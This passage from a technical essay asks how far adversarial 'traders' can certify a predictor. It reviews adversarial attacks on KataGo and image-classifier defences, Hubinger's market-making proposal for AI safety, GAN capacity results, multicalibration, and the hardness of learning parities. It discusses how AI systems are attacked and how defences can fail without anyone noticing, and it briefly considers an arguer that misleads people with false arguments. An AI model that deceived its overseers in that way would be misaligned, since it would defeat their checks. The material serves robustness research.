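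The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

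They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. In these games KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which made it much stronger than the best human players. The adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Human amateurs beat both adversaries easily, so an adversary can exploit a program without being good at the game. Similarly, a trader might exploit a predictor without being a good forecaster, so checking that skilled forecasters fail to profit isn't enough to rule out exploitation.

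KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The adversary won none of 50 games against a later KataGo network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences, one of which closely resembles training a predictor against a trader. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary, losing only a few percent of those games. The adversary trained against it in the last round still won 42% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

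In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did rather poorly against the version of KataGo it was trained to beat. If the experiment had ended after one of those rounds, the defence would have looked successful. But the final adversary also beat all three of those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these versions were no more robust than the last one, and that their original adversaries did poorly because they got stuck in training.

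The other defences did no better. KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions to its training, but a new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, and it lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary. Both programs examined 65,536 positions per move.

Defending against any fixed adversary took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to produce varied attacks with less computing power, or letting the defended program keep learning while opponents try to exploit it. The second suggestion would restore some of the advantage that a predictor loses when its developers freeze it.

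### Image classifiers

Changes too small for a person to notice can usually make an image classifier give a wrong answer about a picture. The standard way to find such changes is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Researchers have proposed many defences and tested them with this attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding a step with sudden jumps or random changes. The harmful pictures still existed, but the usual search could not find them. When calculating the gradient, they replaced a step that had sudden jumps with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the random changes. Their attacks reduced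 accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the other. They point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one.

Researchers then began testing their defences against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and defeated every one.

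One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to a picture changed which values were kept, so the error jumped around and its gradient was a poor guide to which changes would increase it. The defence's designers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the picture at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Combining the defence with training on adversarial pictures gave less protection than the training alone.

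This is a worrying precedent for a predictor trained to limit a trader's winnings. The predictor can do so by removing profitable bets or by making them harder for that trader to find, and the trader's winnings look the same either way.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate attacks like theirs, because each needed careful adjustment to the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published image defences on their own. Success is easy to check by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the altered images. If agents become good at this, a developer could have them design many different traders for each predictor instead of retraining the same one.

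*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences and describes a continuing cycle of new defences and attacks that break them. It also mentions certified defences, which prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Like the kernel method for its class of traders, certified defences provide an upper bound, which attacks cannot. But they typically don't cover every change too small for a person to notice, and they take a lot of computation.

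### A market for arguments

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a direct use of this kind of training. A predictor learns to forecast what a person will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, here called the arguer, learns to produce whatever argument will move the person's view furthest from the current forecast. The predictor sees the argument and forecasts again, and the two repeat this until the forecasts stop changing. The developers then keep the predictor and discard the arguer.

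Hubinger compares the arguer to a trader who can influence the event being traded. If the price is $p$ and the trader can change the event's probability to $q$, the trader can first buy or sell a share at $p$ and expect to gain $|q-p|$. He infers that when the price no longer moves, it is approximately the probability that would remain after every possible argument.

That inference requires an arguer that would have found any argument that could move the forecast. Otherwise, a stable forecast means only that this arguer found no argument that moved it. Discarding the arguer then leaves a frozen predictor, which people may question on new subjects or confront with new arguments. Hubinger doesn't expect the arguer to be much use by then, because its goal changes every time the predictor incorporates one of its arguments.

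Forecasts can also stop changing for bad reasons. A comment on the post suggests that the arguer's first message might persuade the person to read no further, and then the forecasts would settle immediately. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true ones, even after they have heard every counterargument.

Another comment warns that the forecasts may never settle, because the arguer can change its argument whenever the predictor catches up. This problem is well known in research on games. *ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier methods for finding stable strategies usually cycled or diverged. Its own methods did better in a range of games by directly reducing how much learned opponents could gain, but that amount is again only an estimate of true exploitability.

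### How much an arguer can prove

A commenter on Hubinger's post objects that even a perfect arguer is limited by what the person can check. The commenter compares market making with debate, an older proposal in which two models argue for different answers and a person chooses between them. In complexity theory terms, the commenter matches market making with NP, the class of problems whose correct answers have short proofs that are quick to check, and debate with PSPACE, which is probably much larger.

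Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, each side states the sum of each half of the list. They must disagree about at least one half, so they divide that half again. After ten divisions, they are arguing about a single number that the person can look up. An arguer that has to convince the person directly needs 1,023 additions.

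The commenter also imagines a large number of coin flips, of which the person can inspect only a few, one at a time. The person counts each unseen coin as half a head. If 900 of 1,000 coins landed heads and there is time to show only ten, the person's estimate rises from 500 to at most 505. A predictor that outputs 505 has correctly forecast the person's final estimate, but it undercounts the heads by 395.

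Hubinger replied that the arguer could save time by citing the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. To show that a list has a certain sum, the arguer would quote the predictor's sums for the two halves, and the person would add them. If no such argument can ever change the predictor's answers, the predictor must be right about every single number, therefore about every pair, and so on up to the whole list, so it would give the correct sum at once.

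The commenter doubted that the person should trust unchecked answers, since wrong answers can support each other. For example, a predictor can use $8-5=2$ to support $2+5=8$, and vice versa. Hubinger accepted that the person would need to break questions into ones that are really smaller. His proof also assumes that no permitted argument changes the predictor's output on any list, and the fact that a training run has stopped doesn't establish this.

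Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) have since tried the idea with language models in *From Competition to Coordination*. They prompted two copies of the same model to act as predictor and arguer, without training either against the other. They stopped when the last three forecasts were within 20 percentage points of each other, or after ten forecasts. Forecasts of 42%, 50% and 58% would meet the first condition, even though the predicted answer had changed from no to yes.

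The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 11 to 18 points of accuracy over its first answers on five sets of questions, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost accuracy on four of the five. Gho and colleagues write that they assumed both sides would act in good faith and did not study deceptive arguers. Their experiment therefore gives some evidence that exchanging arguments can improve answers, but almost none about how well the final forecasts would withstand a determined opponent.

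### When failure is informative

Despite these examples, some failed attacks are still useful evidence. Athalye and colleagues also examined a defence that trained the classifier on adversarial pictures and did not spoil the gradient. It kept 47% accuracy under their attacks, in line with its designers' claims. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still lists this kind of training among the few defences that hold up, though it protects only against the type of change used in training. In that time, many people with different methods had good reason to break it, and their failure is much better evidence than a single failed attack by the defence's own designers.

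Learned opponents can also come close to the true maximum. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained networks with a tree search against frozen players. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, the networks reached 86% to 97% of the true value.

The paper also reports results for three very simple strategies in no-limit hold'em with four possible actions, where exploitability can be calculated exactly by hand. Against a player who always folds, the paper's method found all of the exploitability. Against one who acts at random, it found 98.9%, compared with 64.6% for local best response. Against one who always calls, it found only 69%, compared with 99.1% for local best response. The larger of two lower bounds is still a lower bound, so using both methods gives at least 98.9% in all three cases.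 This is a strong argument for testing a predictor with several different kinds of trader.

Accuracy in small games may not carry over to large ones. In chess, the same method learned to exploit a program early in its training but not later. The program was still weak, and even with search it could not beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think their learner never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

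They also argue that the effort needed to find an exploit is worth measuring in its own right. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since an opponent can beat either every time, but an exploit for the first is far harder to find. By this measure, the defences in Go helped. When the KataGo from the nine-round experiment examined 4,096 positions per move, a newly trained adversary won only 4% of games and had stopped improving after 1,401 days of computing on a single graphics processor. A second new adversary also failed when KataGo searched deeply.

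However, the ninth-round adversary won 42% of games against the same KataGo with sixteen times as much search. It had received more than five times as much training as the first of the two failed adversaries.

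## How much a network of fixed size can detect

The poker and Go results show that a search for exploits can fail badly. Suppose instead that training always finds the most profitable setting of the trader's weights. If that trader makes nothing from a frozen predictor, no other setting would make anything either, which establishes the architecture-wide guarantee for the questions it traded. The prices may still be wrong in ways that no network of that size can exploit, and how wrong they can be depends on the trader's capacity.

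### Fooling a million parameters

The best-known theorem on what a network of fixed size can detect comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into, for example, pictures of faces, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can do no better than guess. Arora, Ge and colleagues asked what that outcome proves about the generator in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017).

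A discriminator $D$ gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is the distribution of real pictures and $\nu$ the distribution of generated ones, the best discriminator in a class achieves a gap of

$$d(\mu,\nu)=\max_{D}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\bigr|.$$

Arora and colleagues prove that if the discriminators have $p$ parameters, a generator can keep this gap below $\varepsilon$ while producing only about $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ different pictures.

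To see why, suppose the generator produces only $m$ real pictures drawn at random. For any one discriminator, the chance that the gap between its average score on the sample and its average on all real pictures exceeds $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with $m\varepsilon^2$. There are infinitely many discriminators, but a tiny change in the weights hardly changes the scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of weight settings. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly $p\log(p/\varepsilon)$. Once $m\varepsilon^2$ is well above this logarithm, it is very unlikely that any discriminator has a gap above $\varepsilon$.

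For a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 1.4 billion pictures, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. If each parameter takes 8 bits, one can count the settings directly and get a definite figure. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ of them, and a standard bound on sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the chance that any of them has a gap above 0.1 at no more than $2^{8{,}000{,}001}e^{-0.02m}$. With 280 million pictures this is effectively zero. (This calculation and the ones about traders below are illustrations and come from none of the papers.)

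The generator can fool the discriminator without copying its training pictures, because any large random sample of real pictures would also work. Showing the discriminator more real pictures doesn't help it detect this, because it is limited by its capacity.

A trader's profit can take the same form as the discriminator's gap. In Kosoy's version of the theory, a gambler's average gain is the bet's real average payout minus its average payout under the forecast. Suppose a predictor must forecast rain on each of the next 1,000 days, and the weather behaves like coin tosses. There are about $10^{301}$ possible 1,000-day records. The predictor could pick 280 million of them at random and treat all the others as impossible. If a single bet on the whole record pays between nothing and a dollar, no million-parameter trader could then expect to gain more than ten cents from it.

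A trader that traded every day would do much better. After about 28 days, only one or two of the 280 million records would still match the weather so far. The predictor would soon be certain about the next day and wrong half the time, so a trader that bought when the price was zero and sold when it was a dollar would earn 50 cents a day on average.

Repeated trading doesn't help with separate questions whose answers have no pattern. Suppose 280 million yes-or-no questions are each settled by a coin toss and priced at 50 cents. For almost every set of outcomes, no setting of the network's million 8-bit parameters earns more than an average of ten cents a question when trading at most one share in each. Someone who knew the answers would earn 50 cents. To earn ten cents, a trader has to be right 60% of the time, which takes at least 0.029 bits of stored information per question. That comes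 to about 8.1 million bits in total, and the weights hold only 8 million.

### Counting the faces

Arora and colleagues prove that a generator with so little variety can win, but training might never produce one. Arora and Zhang (2017) investigated this in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* by estimating how many different pictures several well-known GANs could make. They used the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a batch of $s$ random pictures contains a duplicate about half the time, the generator makes roughly $s^2$ different pictures.

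A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person checked them for near-duplicates. Batches of 400 faces from DCGAN, an image generator trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests DCGAN produces at most 160,000 different faces, fewer than in the training set. With ALI, another design, it took batches of 1,000 to find duplicates as often, which suggests about a million different faces. The duplicates from DCGAN were not copies of training photographs.

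The variety of a single model's output could differ a lot between kinds of object. A GAN trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object produced repeats in batches of 50 cars or frogs, but only in batches of 500 ships or aeroplanes. By the same arithmetic (50 squared), it made about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The number of different faces the generators produced grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as expected if capacity were the limit. They call this a crude first test. Their discriminators were also trained in the ordinary way, so some of the lost variety may come from poor optimisation.

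The birthday test can mislead if one picture is very common. A generator that produced the same face 10% of the time would soon repeat itself even if its other faces were highly varied, although producing one face so often would also be a fault. Later designs did somewhat better relative to their training data. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reports about 60,000 different faces from a model trained on 20,000. But Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* that the training objective behind ALI can't prevent a severe loss of variety either.

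*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai et al., 2018) shows that a GAN can learn the real distribution from a polynomial number of samples if its discriminators are good at telling apart the distributions that its particular generators can produce. This suggests designing a market's trader around the mistakes that the predictor's architecture is likely to make, instead of simply making the trader larger.

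### What training for accuracy already achieves

A predictor trained without traders may still leave little profit for small ones. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network $f$ that predicts from the details $x$ of a case whether the outcome $y$ will be 1 or 0. Training minimises its squared loss $L(f)=\mathbb{E}[(y-f(x))^2]$. The paper examines whether the trained network is multicalibrated, which in trading terms means that no small network could profit from $f$ by using both $x$ and the price $f(x)$.

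The argument starts from a trader $c$ that buys between $-1$ and 1 shares and gains $\beta$ dollars per round on average. Suppose the predictor adds $\beta c$ to its price. Its loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f-\beta c)^2\bigr]=L(f)-2\beta^2+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]\le L(f)-\beta^2.$$

If any price is below 0 or above 1, moving it back into range can only reduce the loss further. So if a trader earns ten cents a round, the predictor can use that trader to cut its loss by at least 0.01.

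If $f$ has $n$ ReLU units and the trader has $k$, the improved predictor needs $n+k+2$ units. Training at size $n$ can't produce a network that large, so the best predictor of size $n$ might still be exploitable. But the best possible loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so there are at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$ at which adding $k+2$ units lowers it by more than $\alpha$. At every other size, if a predictor's loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for that size, no trader with $k$ units can make more than $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$ per round against it.

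For traders with 1,000 units and a limit of about one cent, at most ten million sizes are unlucky, or 1% of the sizes up to a billion. A developer can avoid them altogether by adding a small penalty for each unit and letting training choose the size.

The theorem assumes that training brings the loss close to the global minimum, the lowest loss that any network of that size could achieve. The bound on a trader's profit is the square root of the remaining gap, so if training stops 0.0025 above the minimum, a trader may still earn five cents a round. To rule out profits of more than a cent, the loss has to be within 0.0001 of the minimum. Błasiok and colleagues also assume unlimited data. They warn against concluding that ordinary training makes a network multicalibrated, because they prove nothing about gradient descent. Their result covers cases drawn from the same distribution as the training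 data, so it gives no guarantee for prices on a new kind of question.

Some unlucky sizes exist, at least for predictors limited by how many inputs they read. Suppose 1,001 people vote yes or no at random, and a predictor estimates whether yes wins. It may read any 990 of the votes and combine them in any way. A trader that reads only the other 11 and bets on whichever side leads among them earns more than three cents a round. Błasiok and colleagues use examples like this to prove that their count of unlucky sizes is about right for such predictors. They don't know whether it is right for neural networks.

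### Calibration in language models

Language models provide some evidence that ordinary training finds improvements of this kind. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models open-ended questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and grouped answers with the same meaning. A model's confidence is the share of its answers in the largest group, and the model is calibrated if its most common answer is right that often.

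Over 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters did well. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning also spoiled calibration in mathematics. Base models became underconfident on school problems because their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

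The proposed explanation resembles the argument of Błasiok and colleagues. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it could reduce its loss by giving its top answer less probability in those cases. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type is left. They conjecture that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this type is easy to learn if the model can predict in advance which answers it is likely to give. They prove only weaker versions of these two claims. In support, they trained small add-ons to predict several models' answers, and the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

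A trader that saw only a base model's confidence would therefore find little to exploit in short answers, but one that also read the question might find much more. A model can be overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about history and still be calibrated overall. In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

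### One pass or many steps

The trader networks considered so far read their inputs and produce an order in a single pass. Language models can do more computation on harder problems by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back before answering.

These models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. In a single pass, a transformer uses the same number of layers regardless of the text's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that this restricts it to a fairly small class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, some of which take majority votes. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ doesn't include deciding whether a route exists between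 two points on a map of one-way streets. If the predictor misprices questions about routes on large maps, a single-pass trader may be unable to tell which prices are wrong.

Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ intermediate tokens (words or pieces of words) for an input of length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\bigl(t(n)^2+n^2\bigr),$$

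where $\mathsf{TIME}$ means the problems that a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can solve in that many steps, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. The transformer simulates one step of the machine with each token it writes, and looks back over earlier tokens to recover the machine's memory. With a logarithmic number of tokens, it gains little and still can't solve the route problem under the usual conjectures. With polynomially many, transformers solve exactly the problems that take polynomial time, which is also the time limit for an efficiently computable trader. The simulation assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of normalising numbers inside the network.

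For each problem, a single transformer with fixed weights, width and number of layers handles inputs of every length. The number of tokens it writes and reads back grows, and so does the precision of its arithmetic, which must increase with the logarithm of the total length so that the network can keep track of positions. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, and numbering a trillion takes 40.

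Other constructions apply more layers to longer inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies transformers that repeat a block of layers, with the same weights, more often as the input grows. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes one such network, which solves the route problem by doubling with each repeat the length of the routes it has checked. It needs ten repeats for 1,000 points, but its working space grows polynomially. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the precision low and adds layers instead, with 58 for runs of about a million tokens and 108 for a trillion.

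These results would mean much less if each input length could have its own weights, as in some earlier work that *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) discusses. The weights for day $n$ could then contain the answer for day $n$, even if no program could compute it. That paper allows different weights for each length but requires that a program with very little memory generate them.

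Fixing the weights still doesn't give one transformer that can act as every efficient trader. In the theorem, the transformer depends on the problem, because its weights encode the rules of the machine it simulates. The weights could instead encode a universal machine, which runs any program it reads, but then somebody has to choose the program and put it in the input, as with the network trader for provability induction.

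The trader could try out programs itself, much as TradingFirm does, but there are about a trillion programs of 40 bits alone. Its time limit also keeps it from covering some traders. If it writes $n^3$ tokens on day $n$ from an input of length $n$, its whole computation takes at most about $n^6$ steps by the upper bound above, while the universal guarantee also covers traders that need $n^7$. A single transformer could at best cover all traders whose running time is below some fixed power of $n$, which would still be a large class.

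Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that real models can only process text up to a fixed length, such as 256,000 tokens. A trader that wrote $n^2$ tokens on day $n$ would reach that limit shortly after day 500, and its daily output could not grow further.

A trader that reasons in words must also follow the continuity rule. If it read today's prices before writing, a tiny price change could alter a word and make its order jump. It would have to reason only from past prices and finish by writing a formula that gives its order as a function of today's prices, as the original traders do.

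### Making the trader larger

What a trader can detect depends on which cases it checks as well as on its size. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) divides the possible cases into two halves and supposes that the predictor can make mistakes only in the second. It compares two equally large classes of tests, one that ignores the first half and one that ignores the second. A predictor can pass every test that ignores the second half and still be completely wrong there. Extra parameters wouldn't help a trader that also ignored the second half.

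Even with all the relevant inputs, every class of traders misses something wherever the predictor is unsure. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, show how to sort the questions into groups so that, within each large group, the tests in a given class can hardly tell the true answers from biased coin tosses. Suppose 30% of the answers in one group are yes and the predictor charges 30 cents for each question. They prove that the group contains a set of at least 60% of its questions on which no test in the class does much better than guessing. Someone who knew all the answers could make an average profit of 42 cents a question across the group by buying when the answer is yes and selling when it is no.

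A larger trader can shrink this hidden profit by learning a pattern that needs a larger network, if the answers have one, or by memorising the answers. The 280 million coin-toss answers would fit in 35 megabytes of weights, but memorising them would give the trader no advantage on the next question.

There is a direct link between a trader's size and the accuracy it can test for. Suppose another forecaster $g$ is more accurate than the predictor $f$. A trader can run $g$ and buy $g(x)-f(x)$ shares, and a little algebra gives its average gain:

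$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-f)(y-f)\bigr]=\tfrac12\bigl(L(f)-L(g)\bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-f)^2\bigr].$$

A trader that contains a better forecaster than the predictor can gain at least half the difference between their squared losses on each question. So if no trader of a given size can earn more than a cent a question, no forecaster small enough to fit inside such a trader has a squared loss more than 0.02 below the predictor's. We learn very little from this bound when the trader is much smaller than the predictor, because few people would expect a small network to forecast better. The bound is more informative when the trader is larger, since it then implies that even a larger predictor would be hardly any more accurate on these questions.

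But a small predictor may be unable to pass that test. According to a lemma that Casacuberta and colleagues build on, a predictor can limit every test in a class to a gain of $\varepsilon$ by combining about $1/\varepsilon^2$ members of the class, if the tests don't take the price as an input. For a limit of ten cents, the predictor would be roughly a hundred times the size of one trader, up to a constant factor. A predictor smaller than the trader has no such assurance, and it will lose money whenever a larger network could forecast noticeably better. The trader's profit would then measure how much accuracy the predictor loses by being small, which may be worth knowing even though the predictor fails the test.

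## Whether training finds the profitable bets

The capacity results assume that training finds the trader's most profitable weights. That assumption can fail completely. A small network can represent some patterns that gradient descent has practically no chance of finding, even though a textbook algorithm finds them in a fraction of a second.

Suppose a predictor prices a long series of statements, each about a new random string of 100 bits. A statement is true if its string has an odd number of 1s in certain positions, which are the same for every string. This kind of rule is called a parity. The predictor doesn't know which positions count, so it prices every statement at 50 cents. The deductive process settles each statement a day later.

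Each settled statement gives an equation. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. A string $x$ with answer $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false) satisfies

$$s_1x_1+s_2x_2+\dots+s_{100}x_{100}\equiv y \pmod 2,$$

which means that the two sides are both odd or both even. Gaussian elimination, the school method of solving simultaneous equations by subtracting one from another, works here too. A hundred random equations pin down the hidden subset 29% of the time, and 110 do so 99.9% of the time. Solving them takes about a million steps. From then on, the trader buys a share of every true statement and sells a share of every false one, earning 50 cents each time. This trader is efficiently computable, so the prices violate the universal guarantee.

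A network can also represent the finished rule. One hidden layer of 150 ReLU units, with about 15,000 weights, is enough for any parity of 100 bits. The prices therefore violate the architecture-wide guarantee for that network as well. But if gradient descent trains the network, it will almost certainly make no profit.

### A landscape with no slope

A trader that has 49 of 50 positions right earns no more than one that guesses, because the missing position holds a 1 in half of the strings and the trader gets all of those wrong. Of the $2^{100}$ possible subsets, one earns 50 cents a share and the rest earn nothing on average, so training has no partial success to build on.

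A network can also compute rules that are not parities, and one might hope that some of these would lead towards the right answer. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that they give almost no help. Let $F_h(w)$ be the training objective when the weights are $w$ and the hidden rule is $h$, drawn at random from a set $\mathcal H$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_h\bigl\|\nabla F_h(w)-\mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\bigr\|^2\le\frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal H|}.$$

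The left side measures how much the gradient depends on which rule is true. On the right, $G(w)^2$ bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output, and $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of possible rules.

To see why, write $h(x)$ as 1 for true and $-1$ for false. A trader that orders $T(x)$ shares at 50 cents gains $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[T(x)h(x)]$ on average, half its correlation with the rule. The gradient for each weight is therefore the average of some function $g(x)$ times $h(x)$, up to a constant. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. The squares of $g$'s components along all $2^{100}$ axes add up to at most the average of $g^2$, so a typical component is very small.

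The theorem requires that the possible rules be uncorrelated with each other, as parities are when the strings are uniformly random, and that the network's output be differentiable in its weights. The objective must be either squared error or a function, with slope at most 1, of the output times the correct answer. The trader's profit is one such function. The bound holds at any fixed setting of the weights and for any architecture, so it also applies to deeper or wider networks.

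For 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is typically no larger than $G/2^{50}$, or about one part in $10^{15}$. The 32-bit numbers common in training keep only about seven significant digits. Even with perfect arithmetic, distinguishing such a small signal from sampling error would take on the order of $2^{100}$ settled statements. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiments, a network with ample capacity did no better than guessing once the strings reached about 30 bits.

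If the predictor is also a network trained by gradient descent, the same bound applies to it, which would explain why it sets the price at 50 cents. Two networks trained in the same way can share a blind spot, and the trader would then be expected to fail even if the prices were wrong every time.

The bound is much weaker if only a few positions count, because there are then fewer possible rules:

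| Positions that count, out of 100 | Possible subsets | Largest typical signal, as a share of $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 1/70 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1/402 |
| 5 | 75 million | 1/8,700 |
| 10 | $1.7\times10^{13}$ | 1/4,200,000 |
| 50 | $1.0\times10^{29}$ | 1/$(3\times10^{14})$ |

Gradient descent does learn parities of a few positions. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show that with slightly noisy gradients, a polynomial number of steps is enough to learn random parities of $k$ positions if and only if $k$ stays constant as the strings grow. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, learns sparse parities at close to the computational limit. So a trained trader's failure to profit is fairly good evidence against simple patterns that involve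 two or three inputs, but very poor evidence against patterns that involve fifty.

### Auditing a class of traders

Parities are an extreme case, so one might ask whether some other method could reliably find a profitable trader in any class that contains one. Learning theorists call this weak agnostic learning. Whenever some rule in the class $\mathcal C$ has a correlation of at least $\alpha$ with the answers, an $(\alpha,\beta)$-weak agnostic learner must return a rule with a correlation of at least $\beta$, where $\beta$ may be smaller than $\alpha$. At a price of 50 cents, the learner must find a trader that earns at least $\beta/2$ whenever one in the class could earn at least $\alpha/2$.

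*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan et al., 2022) assumes a weak learner, which is a method of this kind. If a search with such a method finds no profitable bet, then no trader the architecture can express would profit by more than a set margin. The paper uses this result to determine when its predictor needs no more correction.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proved that auditing a decision program for fairness is essentially the same task. In their first example, a parity of two bits, a program accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so an audit by race or by sex finds nothing wrong, even though the program rejects every black woman.

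The proof shows that an efficient method for auditing gives one for prediction, and vice versa, with a small loss in accuracy. If the program treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to the group helps to predict the program's decisions. Suppose it accepts 50% of all applicants, but 60% of a group that makes up 40% of them. Someone who guesses "accept" for members and "reject" for the rest is right 58% of the time. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group that the program treats differently.

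The difficulty remains even without a trader. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proves that learning a multicalibrated predictor for a class is as hard as weak agnostic learning for that class, and no harder. If a developer could efficiently produce prices that no trader in the class could exploit, those prices would contain a solution to the learning problem.

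This equivalence depends on traders that can read the price. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a predictor against which no trader in a class that ignores the price can profit. Its prices nevertheless have no usable connection with the answers, even though one rule in the class has a correlation of one half with them. If the predictor is also calibrated overall, betting on whichever side the price favours does at least as well as the best rule in the class.

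For many classes, the learning problem is hard in the worst case. Linear threshold functions, which a single network unit can compute, add up weighted inputs and answer yes if the total reaches a threshold. Kearns and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time audit for these functions works on every distribution of cases. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) finds that auditing them is hard even when the data are normally distributed, though it gives a method with guarantees for those whose threshold is zero.

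Running a search repeatedly also doesn't generally make it more sensitive. Suppose a training method reliably finds a profitable trader whenever the class contains one that earns more than ten cents a share. Standard techniques can turn it into a method that comes within about ten cents of the best trader. But Casacuberta and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no general technique can turn it into a method that finds five-cent opportunities.

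Worst-case results needn't apply to any particular market. Kearns and colleagues point out that practitioners routinely succeed on learning problems that are hard in theory. They used simple linear regression in place of a perfect learner, and it was good enough to audit and train classifiers on a real crime dataset with groups defined by 18 attributes. But when such a shortcut finds nothing, that doesn't prove there was nothing to find.

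### Exploits that nobody can find

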